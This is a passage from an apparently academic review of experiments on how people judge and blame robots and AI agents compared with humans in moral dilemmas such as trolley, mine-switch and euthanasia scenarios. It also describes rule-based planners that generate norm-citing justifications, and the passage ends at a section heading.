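Kneer and Viehoff's own evidence counts against the idea that people expect robots to be more utilitarian than humans. Chen and Xie report that in Kneer and Viehoff's scenarios, where a resource was scarce, people said more often of AI agents than of humans that they should put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and can either draw lots or treat the patient who would benefit most. If the pattern holds there, more people would tell an AI agent to draw lots than would tell a human doctor.

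Kneer and Viehoff also suggest why the standard dilemmas show so little difference. Most participants already favour saving the larger number, whether a human or a machine decides, so the type of agent can change few opinions.

Decisions about dying patients show yet another pattern. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, ran eight experiments with 5,837 participants. In the basic story, set in 2051, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never wake up. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on. On a seven-point scale, participants who read the story in English approved of turning it off 0.76 points less when the robot did it than when the human did, and Czech speakers approved 0.52 points less. In both groups, approval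 of keeping it on was about the same for either doctor.

On average, participants preferred turning the life support off, yet they judged the robot more harshly for doing so. In the rescue experiments, people had judged it more harshly for the less popular choice. The idea that people hold robots more strictly to the most prominent norm doesn't explain both results, unless participants privately regarded ending Andy's life as the more serious act even while approving of it.

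The objection remained even when a human made the final decision. In some versions, one agent recommended turning off the life support and another decided whether to do it. Approval was highest when both were human and lowest when both were machines. It was also lower when a human doctor followed an AI's recommendation than when the doctor followed a senior physician's.

In the fourth experiment by Laakasuo and colleagues, 830 participants read about a human or robot doctor whose terminally ill patient is conscious, cannot breathe properly and repeatedly asks for help to die. The doctor withholds treatment, removes the respirator, gives pain relief that also kills the patient, or sedates the patient so deeply that death follows. Participants approved of the robot significantly less than of the human in every case except the removal of the respirator, where the gap was 0.29 points (p = .15).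 Even that exception may be due to chance, since the overall analysis found no significant evidence that the gap varied with the method. These results are narrower than the claim in the paper's summary that the gap disappears when the doctor carries out active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection.

In the last two experiments, Laakasuo and colleagues traced part of the lower approval to doubts about the robot's competence and to difficulty understanding its decisions. They treat all eight experiments as exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently.

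### When participants hear about the engineers

A robot's behaviour comes from decisions people made when they built it, but most of these stories leave those people out. In August 2025, Chen and Xie tested whether mentioning the builders changes the norms people apply. They recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to approximate the population by sex, age and ethnicity, and gave each person one of four versions of the mine dilemma.

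In one version a repairman stands at the switch, and in another an advanced repair robot does, as in 2015. A third adds that the company's engineers programmed the robot. In the fourth, the programmed robot is still at the switch, but participants judge the engineers. Participants say whether it is permissible to program the robot to divert the train and whether the engineers should do so. All the questions were yes-or-no.

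| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The agent should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programming by engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The experiment gives little support to the idea that people expect robots to be more utilitarian than humans. Equal shares of participants thought that the repairman and the robot were permitted to divert the train. More thought that the robot should divert it than thought the repairman should, but the difference of 5.6 percentage points was not significant (p = .143). With roughly 250 people in each group, the true difference could range from slightly below zero to about 13 points. The result therefore doesn't rule out a modest difference in the norms people apply to robots and humans,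 though a large one is unlikely.

Approval fell when the story mentioned the engineers. Chen and Xie call this a programmer visibility effect and conclude that people apply stricter, more rule-based norms once they can see the human design behind a machine. The differences between the four groups were significant overall, for permissibility (p = .034) and more clearly for what the agent should do (p = .006). The individual comparisons are less secure:

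| Comparison | Change in "permissible" | Change in "should" |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed robot against robot | −9.2 points (p = .029) | −10.4 points (p = .008) |
| Engineers against robot | −8.1 points (p = .053) | −13.4 points (p = .001) |
| Programmed robot against repairman | −9.3 points (p = .027) | −4.8 points (p = .233) |
| Engineers against repairman | −8.2 points (p = .050) | −7.8 points (p = .058) |

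Five of the eight p-values lie between .027 and .058, close enough to the conventional limit of .05 that a few different answers could have moved them across it. A simple correction for eight comparisons would lower the limit to about .006, and only the difference between the engineers and the robot on what they should do would be significant. All eight changes are negative, which is encouraging, but they are not independent evidence because the comparisons share the same four groups. The effect is plausible but needs replication.

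Participants also explained their answers in a sentence or two, and Chen and Xie used a language model to sort the explanations. Deontological reasoning appeared in 17.3 percent of explanations about the robot and 26.7 percent of those about the engineers. The distinction between killing and letting die appeared in 14.2 percent of explanations about the repairman and 12.0 percent about the engineers, but in only 7.2 percent in each of the groups that judged a robot. People seem to think more about who does the killing when judging a human.

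Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the effect. People may accept a sacrifice in an emergency but object to making it a standing rule, as programming does, or they may object to handing such a decision to a machine at all. Another version of the story, in which the company's managers instruct every repairman to divert the train in such cases, could help separate these explanations because it would have a standing rule but no machine. Lower approval in that version would suggest that people object to the rule.

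The story also doesn't specify how the engineers programmed the robot. They might have explicitly instructed it to sacrifice one miner for four, or trained it on data without foreseeing this choice. Chen and Xie think people might judge the explicit instruction more strictly. The effect may therefore be weaker for language-model agents, whose developers mostly shape their behaviour through training. Participants' knowledge and use of AI made no detectable difference to their answers.

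If the effect is real, it also counts against Kneer and Viehoff's explanation for the lack of forks in the standard dilemmas, which is that opinion about them is too settled to move. A sentence about engineers would have changed about one in ten people's answers about the mine train.

Of the 333 participants who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 still thought the agent should do it. They may have felt that killing the miner breaks a rule that still applies, even if saving four lives is the best option left. Researchers who ask only whether an action is permissible, or only whether the agent should take it, may therefore find a difference that they would have missed with the other question.

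### Whether a machine should decide at all

A person can think both that a robot at the switch should save the four miners and that nobody should have put a robot there. In Chen and Xie's study, objections to a robot making life-or-death decisions appeared in 7.6 percent of explanations about the robot and 12.4 percent of those about the programmed robot.

Bigman and Gray measured this objection in 2018. Their American and Canadian participants rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for a human or a machine to make certain decisions. For life-and-death decisions in driving, the average was 4.33 for a human driver and 2.80 for a computer program. For parole decisions, it was 3.42 for a committee and 1.80 for a computer.

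To test whether participants objected because they expected the machine to choose badly, Bigman and Gray told some of them how the decision turned out. In one story, a doctor or a computer system decides to operate on a child with a damaged spine, although the surgery carries a 5 percent risk of death. Even when the child recovered completely, participants rated the computer lower (2.71) than the doctor (3.43).

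People objected less when a human kept the final decision. Of 100 people who could choose who should decide about the surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with advice from the computer. This seems at odds with the life-support experiments, in which people approved less of a human doctor who followed an AI's recommendation. But Bigman and Gray's participants were choosing an arrangement in advance, when advice may seem to have no downside, whereas Laakasuo and colleagues' participants were judging a particular recommendation to let a man die.

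Evidence of the computer's superior skill helped only when people could compare it directly with the doctor. When both had a success rate of 75 percent, 7 percent of participants chose the computer, compared with 72 percent when the computer's rate was 95 percent. But when participants rated only the computer or only the doctor, a success rate of 95 percent instead of 75 made no significant difference. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it describe its own emotions didn't make it significantly more acceptable either.

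People are more open to machines that check whether others follow the rules. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) told 302 American participants about a clothing company that wants to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. Half read that the company had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to enforce them. The rest read that it had no standards yet and needed someone to set them. Participants then used a slider from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI) to show whether they thought a human or an AI in that role would lead to more ethical outcomes.

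The average was 46.9 for enforcing the standards and 34.5 for deciding them (p = .003). Both are below the midpoint of 50, so participants did not prefer the AI in either role, though they were close to indifferent about it as an enforcer. When explaining their answers, 35 percent of the enforcement group mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent of the group that read about deciding the standards. The second group more often wrote that moral questions need a human.

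Nyilasy and colleagues go further, claiming that people rate AI above humans in compliance roles. That claim rests on four other experiments, three of which measured only whether participants would buy the company's products. Willingness to buy running shoes is weak evidence of what people think a machine may do. In the remaining experiment, participants also rated whether the agent's conduct at a bank was appropriate, and the AI did better on those ratings too. But they had read that the bank paid its executives according to profit, so they were comparing the AI with a human who had a reason to cheat. They might have trusted an independent human inspector just as much as the AI.

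### Which differences are stable

The most consistent difference is that people are reluctant to let machines make life-or-death decisions. Bigman and Gray found this reluctance in driving, parole, medicine and war, whether the outcome was good or bad. Their participants answered before chatbots were in common use, but the life-support experiments, with English, Finnish and Czech samples, suggest that the reluctance has persisted in medicine. It varies with the machine's role, and may be small or absent when the machine only enforces rules that people have already made.

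The lack of a large difference between humans and robots in the switch dilemma also looks fairly stable. When the death is a side effect of the rescue, most people want the agent to save the larger number, and they want this about equally of humans and robots.

What people want a machine to choose depends on the scenario. They are more willing for a robot than for a human to sacrifice someone on the footbridge, but also more willing for an AI than for a human to put fairness ahead of total benefit when a resource is scarce. If people generally believed that machines should be utilitarian, we would expect the footbridge result but the opposite of the fairness result. The footbridge result also needs more support, because Zhang, Wu and colleagues did not find it in permissibility ratings.

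The rescue and life-support results are harder to classify because participants rated completed decisions. Chu and Liu found that people judged a decision more moral the more they thought the agent should make it, which is some evidence that approval reflects the underlying norm. But people may also approve less of a robot's decision because they did not want a robot to make it. Laakasuo and colleagues concede that no existing theory reliably predicts where people will judge humans and machines differently. For now, finding out what people expect of a machine in a new situation requires asking them about that situation before the machine acts.

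## Blame for acting and for failing to act

Most people want the robot and the repairman at the mine switch to make the same choice, but they blame the two differently for it. In experiments that Malle and colleagues published in 2015, American participants gave the repairman an average of 60 points of blame for throwing the switch and 12 for leaving it alone. The robot averaged 40 for throwing the switch and 29 for leaving it alone, according to the figures in Scheutz and Malle's later comparison. The robot thus received less blame than the repairman for intervening and more for failing to intervene, a pattern called the human–robot asymmetry.

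### A difference of differences

The size of the asymmetry is one difference subtracted from another:

(robot blame for inaction − robot blame for action) − (human blame for inaction − human blame for action)

For the 2015 averages, this gives (29 − 40) − (12 − 60) = −11 + 48 = 37 points. Zero would mean that holding back instead of acting changes blame by the same amount for both agents.

A result can be positive even when people blame a robot more for acting than for holding back. The robot in the 2015 study, for example, received 11 points more blame for throwing the switch than for not throwing it. In 2016, Malle and Scheutz described the asymmetry more strictly, as robots getting more blame for inaction than for action while humans get the reverse. Only two of the six comparisons in the table below meet that description.

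Grouped by decision, the same four averages show that in 2015 the robot received 17 more points of blame than the repairman for holding back and 20 fewer for acting. These gaps again add up to 37. The total doesn't show whether people are hard on robots that hold back, easy on robots that act, or easy on repairmen who can't bring themselves to kill.

### Results from 2015 to 2025

| Experiment | Human acts | Human holds back | Robot acts | Robot holds back | Asymmetry |
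|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, US | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 | 37 |
| 2016, first experiment, US (neutral wording, mechanical robot) | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 | 27.5 |
| 2016, third experiment, US (text only) | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 30.7 |
| 2016, third experiment, US (picture of a mechanical robot) | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 | 22.8 |
| 2021, first experiment, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 | 10.4 |
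| 2021, second experiment, Japan and US | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 | 8.2 |

Malle and Scheutz recruited 633, 941 and 423 people for the three 2016 experiments through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. In the first experiment, the asymmetry was clear for a mechanical-looking robot (p = .014), but it depended on the wording. Half the participants read that the agent had to decide whether to switch the train onto the side rail. The asymmetry disappeared among the other half, who read that the agent had to decide whether to "direct the train toward the single miner".

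In Scheutz and Malle's harsher story, the agent kills one miner as the means of saving four. Their 199 participants blamed the agent more for acting (41.6 points) than for holding back (21.5), whichever agent they judged. Scheutz and Malle thought the asymmetry between agents had probably disappeared because the death was now a means and not a side effect, though they also wondered whether the story's emphasis on saving lives had contributed. But the story also had the agent "direct the train toward the single miner", and in 2016 that wording was enough to remove the asymmetry when the death was only a side effect. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed an asymmetry of 15 points.

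Malle and Scheutz failed to replicate their own result in their second experiment of 2016. Participants blamed every agent more for acting than for holding back. The difference was 18.1 points for the man and 13.4 for the mechanical robot, and the asymmetry of 4.7 points between them was not significant. This is weak evidence against a modest effect, because the true asymmetry could plausibly be anywhere from about −7 to 17 points if ratings varied about as much as in the other experiments.

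In the third experiment, the agent now had to open a chute and drop a heavy cart onto the tracks to save the four miners. The results are statistically borderline, though Malle and Scheutz count the experiment as a success. They report p = .031 for the text-only version, but the test statistic they give (F = 3.55) corresponds to about p = .06 on the usual two-sided test. They report p = .08 for the version with pictures.

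The next experiments were run in Japan, where a 2016 study by Komatsu had not found the American pattern of blame. That study's methods had differed from the American ones in several ways, so Komatsu and colleagues matched them more closely in 2021. They had one professional translate the mine story into Japanese and another translate it back, then compared the two English texts. Among 464 crowdworkers, the asymmetry was 10.4 points (p = .06). Participants blamed the robot significantly more than the repairman for failing to act, but not for acting.

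Their second experiment used the chute story with 712 Japanese students and 422 American online workers. The asymmetry was 8.2 points (p = .02), with no sign that it differed between the countries. In the American sample alone, however, the difference in blame for holding back was not significant (0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 in Japan). The result was clearer in Japan than in the United States, where the finding came from, though the American sample was also 40 percent smaller.

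The early estimates were probably too high. According to Komatsu and colleagues, the published version of Scheutz and Malle's chapter reports an average effect of d = 0.25 across a series of studies with more than 3,000 American participants. If ratings varied as much as in the Japanese samples, this effect equals an asymmetry of roughly 15 points, less than half the 2015 figure.

The asymmetry has replicated less well for judgments of wrongness than for blame. In the second experiment of 2015, 49 percent of participants called the human's action wrong and 15 percent called his inaction wrong, while 13 percent called the robot's action wrong and 30 percent called its inaction wrong. The asymmetry, calculated in the same way as for blame, was 51 percentage points. None of the three experiments of 2016 found a significant asymmetry in wrongness, and in the third it was 11 points (p = .31).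 Zhang, Wu and colleagues note that an earlier study by Komatsu also found no effect of agent or decision on wrongness.

*People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*, published in *Cognition* in 2025, reports the thirteen studies that Chen and Xie cite as evidence that people hold humans and robots to similar norms. Its authors include Komatsu and four of the five people who wrote the 2015 paper, according to Brown University's list of publications. So most of the evidence for the asymmetry comes from one network of collaborators and variants of one story. In *Should Robots Kill?*, Hristova and Grinberg also studied artificial agents in moral dilemmas. Komatsu and colleagues see some agreement between the 2015 results and another study by the same pair, but say its small sample and different methods make the two hard to compare.

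### Leniency toward the human who holds back

In the 2021 chute experiment, participants blamed humans and robots almost equally for acting, but blamed the robot more for failing to act (23.7 points, compared with 14.3 for the human). This could mean that people are especially harsh on a robot that stands by while four miners die.

However, the same numbers could arise without any harshness toward the robot. Suppose people think that any agent deserves 42 points of blame for opening the chute and 24 for leaving it shut, but they feel some sympathy for a human's reluctance and take 10 points off his blame for leaving it shut. The averages are then 42 and 24 for the robot and 42 and 14 for the human. The asymmetry is (24 − 42) − (14 − 42) = 10 points, even though the robot received the blame that people think the decision deserves. Komatsu and colleagues raise this possibility, writing that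 the asymmetry may reflect a special feature of humans and not of robots.

Scheutz and Malle's experiment suggests that this leniency, if it exists, is fragile. Fourteen percent of participants called the human's inaction wrong when they judged him first, but 35 percent did when they had just judged a robot for the same inaction. Perhaps thinking about the robot made them consider the decision itself and stop making allowances for the man. Scheutz and Malle suggest instead that people expect machines to be passive, and that a human who does nothing then looks too much like a machine. Neither explanation is secure, because the sample was small and the result concerns judgments of wrongness rather than blame.

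The 2016 averages seem to contradict the leniency account. In the first experiment, the mechanical robot received only 3.6 points more blame than the man for not throwing the switch, but 23.9 points less for throwing it. Going by these figures, people are lenient toward robots that act.

Part of the explanation may be that the 2016 averages include participants who refused to treat a machine as a target of blame, while the 2021 averages exclude such people. If the 35 percent or so who refused in the first experiment of 2016 all entered zero, everyone else would have given the mechanical robot about 49 points for holding back and 37 for acting. The robot would then be 21 points above the man for holding back and 11 below him for acting. Some of those who refused probably gave higher ratings, so this correction is too large, but it shows that the exclusions can strongly affect whether the robot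 and the man differ more for acting or for holding back. The size of the asymmetry rises only from 27.5 to about 32 points.

Researchers can't tell from average blame ratings for a human and a robot whether people are lenient toward one or harsh toward the other, because there is no neutral agent to compare them with. An experimenter could instead change what participants know about the human, for example by having the repairman in one version of the story leave the switch alone calmly, showing no reluctance. If sympathy explains the asymmetry, participants should blame him about as much as they blame the robot.

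### Sympathy, outcomes and idle machines

Komatsu and colleagues think participants blame the repairman less because they understand why a person would hold back in such a difficult situation. They may not understand a robot's inaction in the same way. In terms of the Path Model, participants see a good reason for the repairman, but not the robot, to leave the switch alone.

The effect of wording in 2016 fits this explanation reasonably well. A sentence about directing the train toward the single miner gives any agent an obvious reason not to act, so participants no longer have to imagine being the robot to see why it might refuse.

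The repairman faces the same terrible choice whether or not he throws the switch, so if people sympathise with the difficulty of his situation, they should also blame him less than a robot for acting. In 2021 they did not. If sympathy is the explanation, it must be for something narrower, such as a person's horror of killing. Participants in 2016 and 2021 answered questions about how trustworthy and intelligent the agent seemed and what robots can feel, but not about how easily they could put themselves in the agent's place. These experiments therefore leave the explanation largely untested.

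Another possibility is that people judge machines mainly by results. Zhang and colleagues describe more than 80 earlier randomised experiments, from which the researchers concluded that people focus on outcomes when judging machines and more on intentions when judging humans. Four people die if the agent holds back and one dies if it acts, so people who judge robots by results should blame a robot more than a human for holding back and less for acting. The 2015 averages show both differences, but the 2021 averages show only the first, as we would expect if people sympathised with a reluctant human.

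People may demand utilitarian robots because they dislike idle machines, and this dislike could also lead them to blame robots more for failing to act. That would be real harshness toward the robot, though people could also feel sympathy for the human. To tell the two apart, a study could give both the robot and the human two ways of acting, as Sundvall and colleagues did in their rescue story, but ask participants about blame.

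### Different norms for humans and robots

If people thought that robots had a stronger duty than humans to save the larger number, they would blame a robot more for failing to do so. A reanalysis by Komatsu and colleagues weakens the 2015 paper's apparent evidence for this belief. In the paper's data, 73.5 percent of participants called the sacrifice permissible for the robot and 65.4 percent for the human, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .36).

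Their own chute experiment is a better test, because norms differed between the two countries. Americans were about equally willing to let a robot (54.8 percent) and a human (56.8 percent) open the chute. In Japan, 50.6 percent considered it permissible for the robot but only 39.7 percent for the human. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this. They reasoned that people in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for life, which makes sacrificing another person less acceptable, but that this does not apply to robots.

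Blame followed a similar pattern in Japan and the United States, so the asymmetry does not seem to require a difference in norms, though such a difference could add to it. The gap in blame for inaction was larger in Japan, where norms differed, than in the United States, where they did not, but the data are too noisy to establish that the size of the gap differs between the countries.

Komatsu and colleagues also separately analyzed participants who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had left it shut. In this group, the robot received almost 17 points more blame than the human, compared with about 9 points more in the full sample. The researchers reason that this group's blame is the most informative because these participants thought that not opening the chute violated a norm.

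That reasoning equates "permissible" with "required". Someone can think an agent may open the chute without thinking it must. If participants tended to believe that the human may open it but the robot must, they would have called opening it permissible for both, but blamed the robot more for leaving it shut. Researchers studying the asymmetry should therefore also ask participants what the agent should do, as Chen and Xie did in 2025. They found only a small, non-significant difference between the robot and the repairman on that question, but they did not ask about blame.

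Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) describe a practical problem for a robot that might have to advise a human coworker in a dilemma like the one at the switch. The robot could recommend doing nothing, since people often blame a human less for that, or recommend acting, since people normally expect a robot to act. Its designers would have to decide whose blame to minimise.

### A drone pilot in the chain of command

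A military setting makes it easier to see where a human might get a justification that a machine lacks. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017; also published as a book chapter in 2019) reports three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. The agent, which was a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI depending on the version, could launch the missile and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack.

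Of the participants who read about the AI, 72 percent were comfortable judging it morally, compared with about half of those who read about the drone. Those who did judge the machines applied the same norms to them as to the pilot, and more than 80 percent said the agent should launch. Even so, the pattern of blame for launching and cancelling differed between the human and the machines.

Malle and colleagues attribute this to the pilot's place in a social structure. A pilot has superiors who give orders and share the burden of the decision. Participants can cite this in the pilot's defence, as a soldier might say that commanders had approved the strike. People less readily see a drone or an AI as part of such a structure, so they explain and justify its decisions differently. The military may have authorised the machine's mission in the same way, but this does not seem to justify the machine's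 choice as much.

This account makes a different prediction from sympathy with reluctance. A chain of command supports whichever option the superiors want. If they want the strike, only a pilot who launches has their backing. Any leniency should then go to the human who acts, whereas in the mine the repairman seems to receive it for holding back. In both cases, people may find justifications for humans more easily than for machines, with the decision they treat leniently depending on which justifications are available.

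The evidence that the chain of command explains the difference is indirect, because the surveys compared kinds of agent without varying the orders. Malle and colleagues write only that the differences "seem to stem from" assumptions about social structures. A more direct test would tell some participants that a commander had given the pilot and the AI the same explicit order, and others that each had to decide alone. If orders explain the difference, the pilot should lose the advantage when acting alone. It is harder to predict whether the AI would benefit from the order, since participants might just transfer the blame to the commander.

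The mine story could be adapted for a similar test by having a foreman tell both the repairman and the robot never to touch the switch while miners are on the side rail. The robot would then have a justification for not acting that requires no emotion. If the asymmetry arises because the robot lacks acceptable reasons, it should shrink.

### What the robot looks like

If people make allowances for agents they can identify with, they should make more for a humanlike robot than for a mechanical one. Malle and Scheutz tested this in 2016 with their comic-style drawings of a humanoid and a mechanical robot. The text described both as "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", so only the pictures differed.

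In the first experiment, participants blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for holding back than for acting. They blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points less for holding back, and the man 20.1 points less. Malle and Scheutz conclude that the asymmetry applies only to mechanical-looking robots, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Only the mechanical robot differed significantly from the man, yet the difference between the two robots was not significant (p = .11). The third experiment produced the same ordering, but the second did not show the asymmetry even for the mechanical robot.

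The result for the stationary AI is also hard to explain. It looked the least human of the four agents in the drawings, yet participants' blame for it followed the human pattern. Malle and Scheutz suspect that most people in 2016 had no clear picture of an "AI" and fell back on general ideas of right and wrong. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results. If it is right, the pattern may have changed since then, because chatbots have given most people a clear picture of an AI.

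Komatsu and colleagues gave participants only the text, then showed them six pictures and asked which robot they had been imagining. All of the Japanese participants and 90 percent of the Americans picked one, and the Japanese more often chose machine-like robots. But the choice of picture was unrelated to how much participants blamed the robot. If appearance strongly influenced blame, participants who had imagined a machine-like robot should have blamed it differently from those who had imagined a humanlike one. Some participants, however, may have imagined nothing in particular until they saw the pictures.

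People can also judge a robot's moral choices more harshly when it looks human. In a University of Helsinki study, participants saw pictures and read stories in which a human, a plain robot or one of two humanoid robots made a decision in a trolley-like dilemma. Participants considered the humanoid robots' decisions less ethically sound than the same decisions by the human or the plain robot, according to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*. This effect is called the "moral uncanny valley", after the "uncanny valley", the unease that people feel about a robot that looks almost but not quite human.

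A follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, found that the effect depends on what the robot decides. Participants condemned creepy robots more than humans or non-creepy robots for sacrificing one person for the greater good. But when the agent did nothing, or otherwise followed the rule against killing, participants approved of the creepy robots most. The creepiest robot was also the only one whose decision to sacrifice someone did not seem to surprise or disappoint participants, once the researchers accounted for how moral they had expected it to be, perhaps because they had already expected it to act badly. These results only partly match earlier findings.

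These studies measured approval rather than blame, so their results can't be combined directly with those of the mine experiments. Both sets of experiments found that people tend to judge a very humanlike robot more harshly for acting than for holding back, as they do a human. But the Helsinki participants were harsher overall on humanoid robots than on people, while Malle and Scheutz found similar blame for both. The drawings may explain this difference, since a friendly cartoon of a humanoid robot is much less likely to disturb anyone than a realistic artificial face.

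### Imagined robots and short stories

Malle and Scheutz point out that researchers cannot stage decisions this grave in live experiments, so they have to rely on stories. Participants vary in how closely they read these stories. In the first 2016 experiment, almost a quarter of participants failed one of two simple questions about the story's events, although only 3.8 percent failed both. Such lapses blur the differences between groups and can easily hide an asymmetry of 10 or 15 points on a 100-point slider.

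The wording of a story may matter as much as the agent. In the 2021 version, the robot "recognizes" that four miners will die and "decides" what to do, which implies that it has a mind. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports what happened when researchers removed such language from their stories. With the original wording, participants rated a human's responsibility and intention higher when the consequences were bad than when they were good. After the researchers removed the mental language and clarified the question about responsibility, participants attributed more intention and praise for good consequences than for bad ones, to both humans and robots. Because the researchers made both changes together, it is unclear which one reversed the result.

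The mine stories also remove most of the uncertainty of a real accident. Participants know that the train cannot stop, that the single miner will not hear it and that throwing the switch will work. A real robot would have only estimates. People might forgive it for not acting if it was unsure about the brakes, or blame it more if its sensors should have removed the doubt.

Most importantly, the experiments tell participants that the robot chose not to act. Someone who finds four dead miners and a motionless robot would not know whether it had weighed the options and refused, failed to notice the train or broken down. In the Path Model these cases raise different questions, and if the robot had broken down, people might blame the maintenance crew and not the robot at all. The experiments therefore measure blame for a robot's decision to hold back, but they cannot show how often people would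 recognise such a decision in a machine that simply did nothing.

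## How an agent produces a justification that cites a norm

Suppose someone asks a robot at the mine switch why it did nothing, and it answers that a rule forbids it to send a train toward a person. If a planning program chose the robot's actions by checking them against written rules, the robot can work out which rule determined its choice. If a language model controls the robot, the answer is newly generated text, which may have little to do with what led to the choice.

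### Planning with written rules

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, describe a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It has enough money for only one of them, though it could pick up both and walk out. The researchers give it two rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time:

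- ⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
- ⟨o⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(o))

G means "always", F "eventually", ¬ "not" and ∧ "and". The robot must never leave the shop holding an object o that it has not bought, and it must eventually leave holding the object. The ⟨o⟩ makes the program count violations separately for each object, so stealing two objects is twice as bad as stealing one.

The robot can't satisfy both rules for both objects, so the program looks for the sequence of actions that violates them least. Each rule has a weight and a priority. For rules of equal priority, the program multiplies each rule's number of violations by its weight and adds up the results. It never breaks a higher-priority rule to satisfy lower-priority ones, however many there are. The rule against stealing has the higher priority here, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch behind.

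The mine dilemma shows what the weights do. Suppose a designer gives the repair robot two rules of equal priority: never divert a train toward a person (weight 3 per person) and let no miner die (weight 2 per miner). The costs are then:

- Throwing the switch: (3 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 5
- Leaving it alone: (3 × 0) + (2 × 4) = 8

The robot throws the switch. If the rule against diverting trains had a weight of 7, throwing the switch would carry a total penalty of 9, and the robot would not throw it. If that rule had a higher priority, the robot would not throw the switch no matter how many miners were on the main track.

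*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes how the program answers a question such as "Why did you throw the switch?" It first checks that the robot did throw the switch, and corrects the questioner if not. It then checks whether the robot could have done anything else. If so, it adds a temporary rule, "do not throw the switch", that outranks all the others, and plans again. The new plan is the best one that leaves the switch alone, and the program compares its cost with the cost of what the robot did.

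The program states the result by turning the logical formulas into English clauses and putting them into ready-made sentences. When someone asks the shopping robot why it didn't leave with everything, it replies that it could have, "but that would have broken more important rules". If pressed, it justifies its decision by citing the stronger rule, saying that leaving with glasses it has not bought is worse than leaving without the watch. When someone asks why it bought the glasses, it can say only that not buying them would have broken no rules of greater importance, since buying the watch would have done equally well.

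The ready-made sentence would be wrong in the mine example. Leaving the switch alone breaks the less important of the two rules, and its cost is higher only because it breaks that rule four times. The robot's follow-up answer would also be odd, because it would mention only three of the four miners. The program lists just enough violations to exceed the cost of the robot's actual choice, and three deaths (a cost of 6) are enough. A justification can therefore mislead people through its wording even when the calculation behind it is right.

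In the 2019 paper, 89 online participants read one of three versions of the shopping dialogues. Those who read the full answers rated their understanding of both the robot's meaning and how it makes decisions higher than those who read vague answers or clumsy translations of the formulas. These ratings measure only how well participants thought they understood. The 2020 paper also cautions that the comparison was mainly about wording, so it does not show that the method of finding reasons is useful.

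An auditor who has the rules, the weights and a log of the robot's actions can repeat the calculation. They can confirm that the alternative was the best one available, and change a weight to see when the decision flips. It is harder to check whether the robot understood its surroundings. The method assumes that the robot knows exactly what each action will do. If its camera missed the miner on the side rail, the justification could rest on a false belief even if the calculation was flawless. The auditor also can't determine whether a death should weigh 2 or 20 by repeating the calculation. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of rules, so the method suits small rulebooks better than large ones.

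### Contrasting one plan with another

"Why did you throw the switch?" usually means "Why did you throw it rather than leave it alone?" In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), about 90 percent of the 168 questions users asked about plans were contrastive in this way. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) extended contrastive explanation to ethics by letting the user name both an alternative and an ethical principle.

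The system has three principles. Under deontology, a plan is permissible if it contains no action that is bad in itself. Under utilitarianism, it must lead to the best outcome the agent can reach, and under the do-no-harm principle, it must not cause anything bad. In the trolley example, each person's death counts as −1 and each person's survival as 1. Pulling the lever saves five people and kills one, so it is worth 5 − 1 = 4, while refraining is worth −5 + 1 = −4. Utilitarianism therefore permits only pulling, but the do-no-harm principle permits only refraining because pulling causes a death.

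Deontology permits both, but only because the researchers gave pulling the lever a value of zero. A designer who considered it killing would give it a negative value, and deontology would then forbid it.

Suppose the system follows the do-no-harm principle and recommends leaving the lever alone. A train conductor asks why it didn't recommend pulling the lever. The system searches for a plan that includes pulling the lever and still satisfies the principle. When it finds none, it drops the principle, makes a plan that includes pulling the lever, and reports that pulling would cause one person's death, whereas refraining would not cause the other five deaths. The conductor can then ask the same question under utilitarianism and learn that pulling is permissible because it saves more lives.

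This helps the conductor explore the options, but the utilitarian answer is not the reason for the original recommendation. A system that can justify a plan under several principles should therefore state which one it used to make the plan.

Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a robot's judgments. They analysed answers from 245 people who had read a robot's verdict on pulling the lever and a reason based on one of the three principles. Some also read the robot's verdict on the alternative. Participants then predicted what the robot would say about pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people.

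People who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing than people who had read the deontological reason did. Both groups had read that pulling the lever was permissible, so they must have used the reason and not just the verdict. This is better evidence of understanding than the ratings in the shopping study, though it covers only one pair of dilemmas. Mentioning the alternative made no significant difference, and Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the contrast for themselves.

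### Refusing an order that is both wrong and impossible

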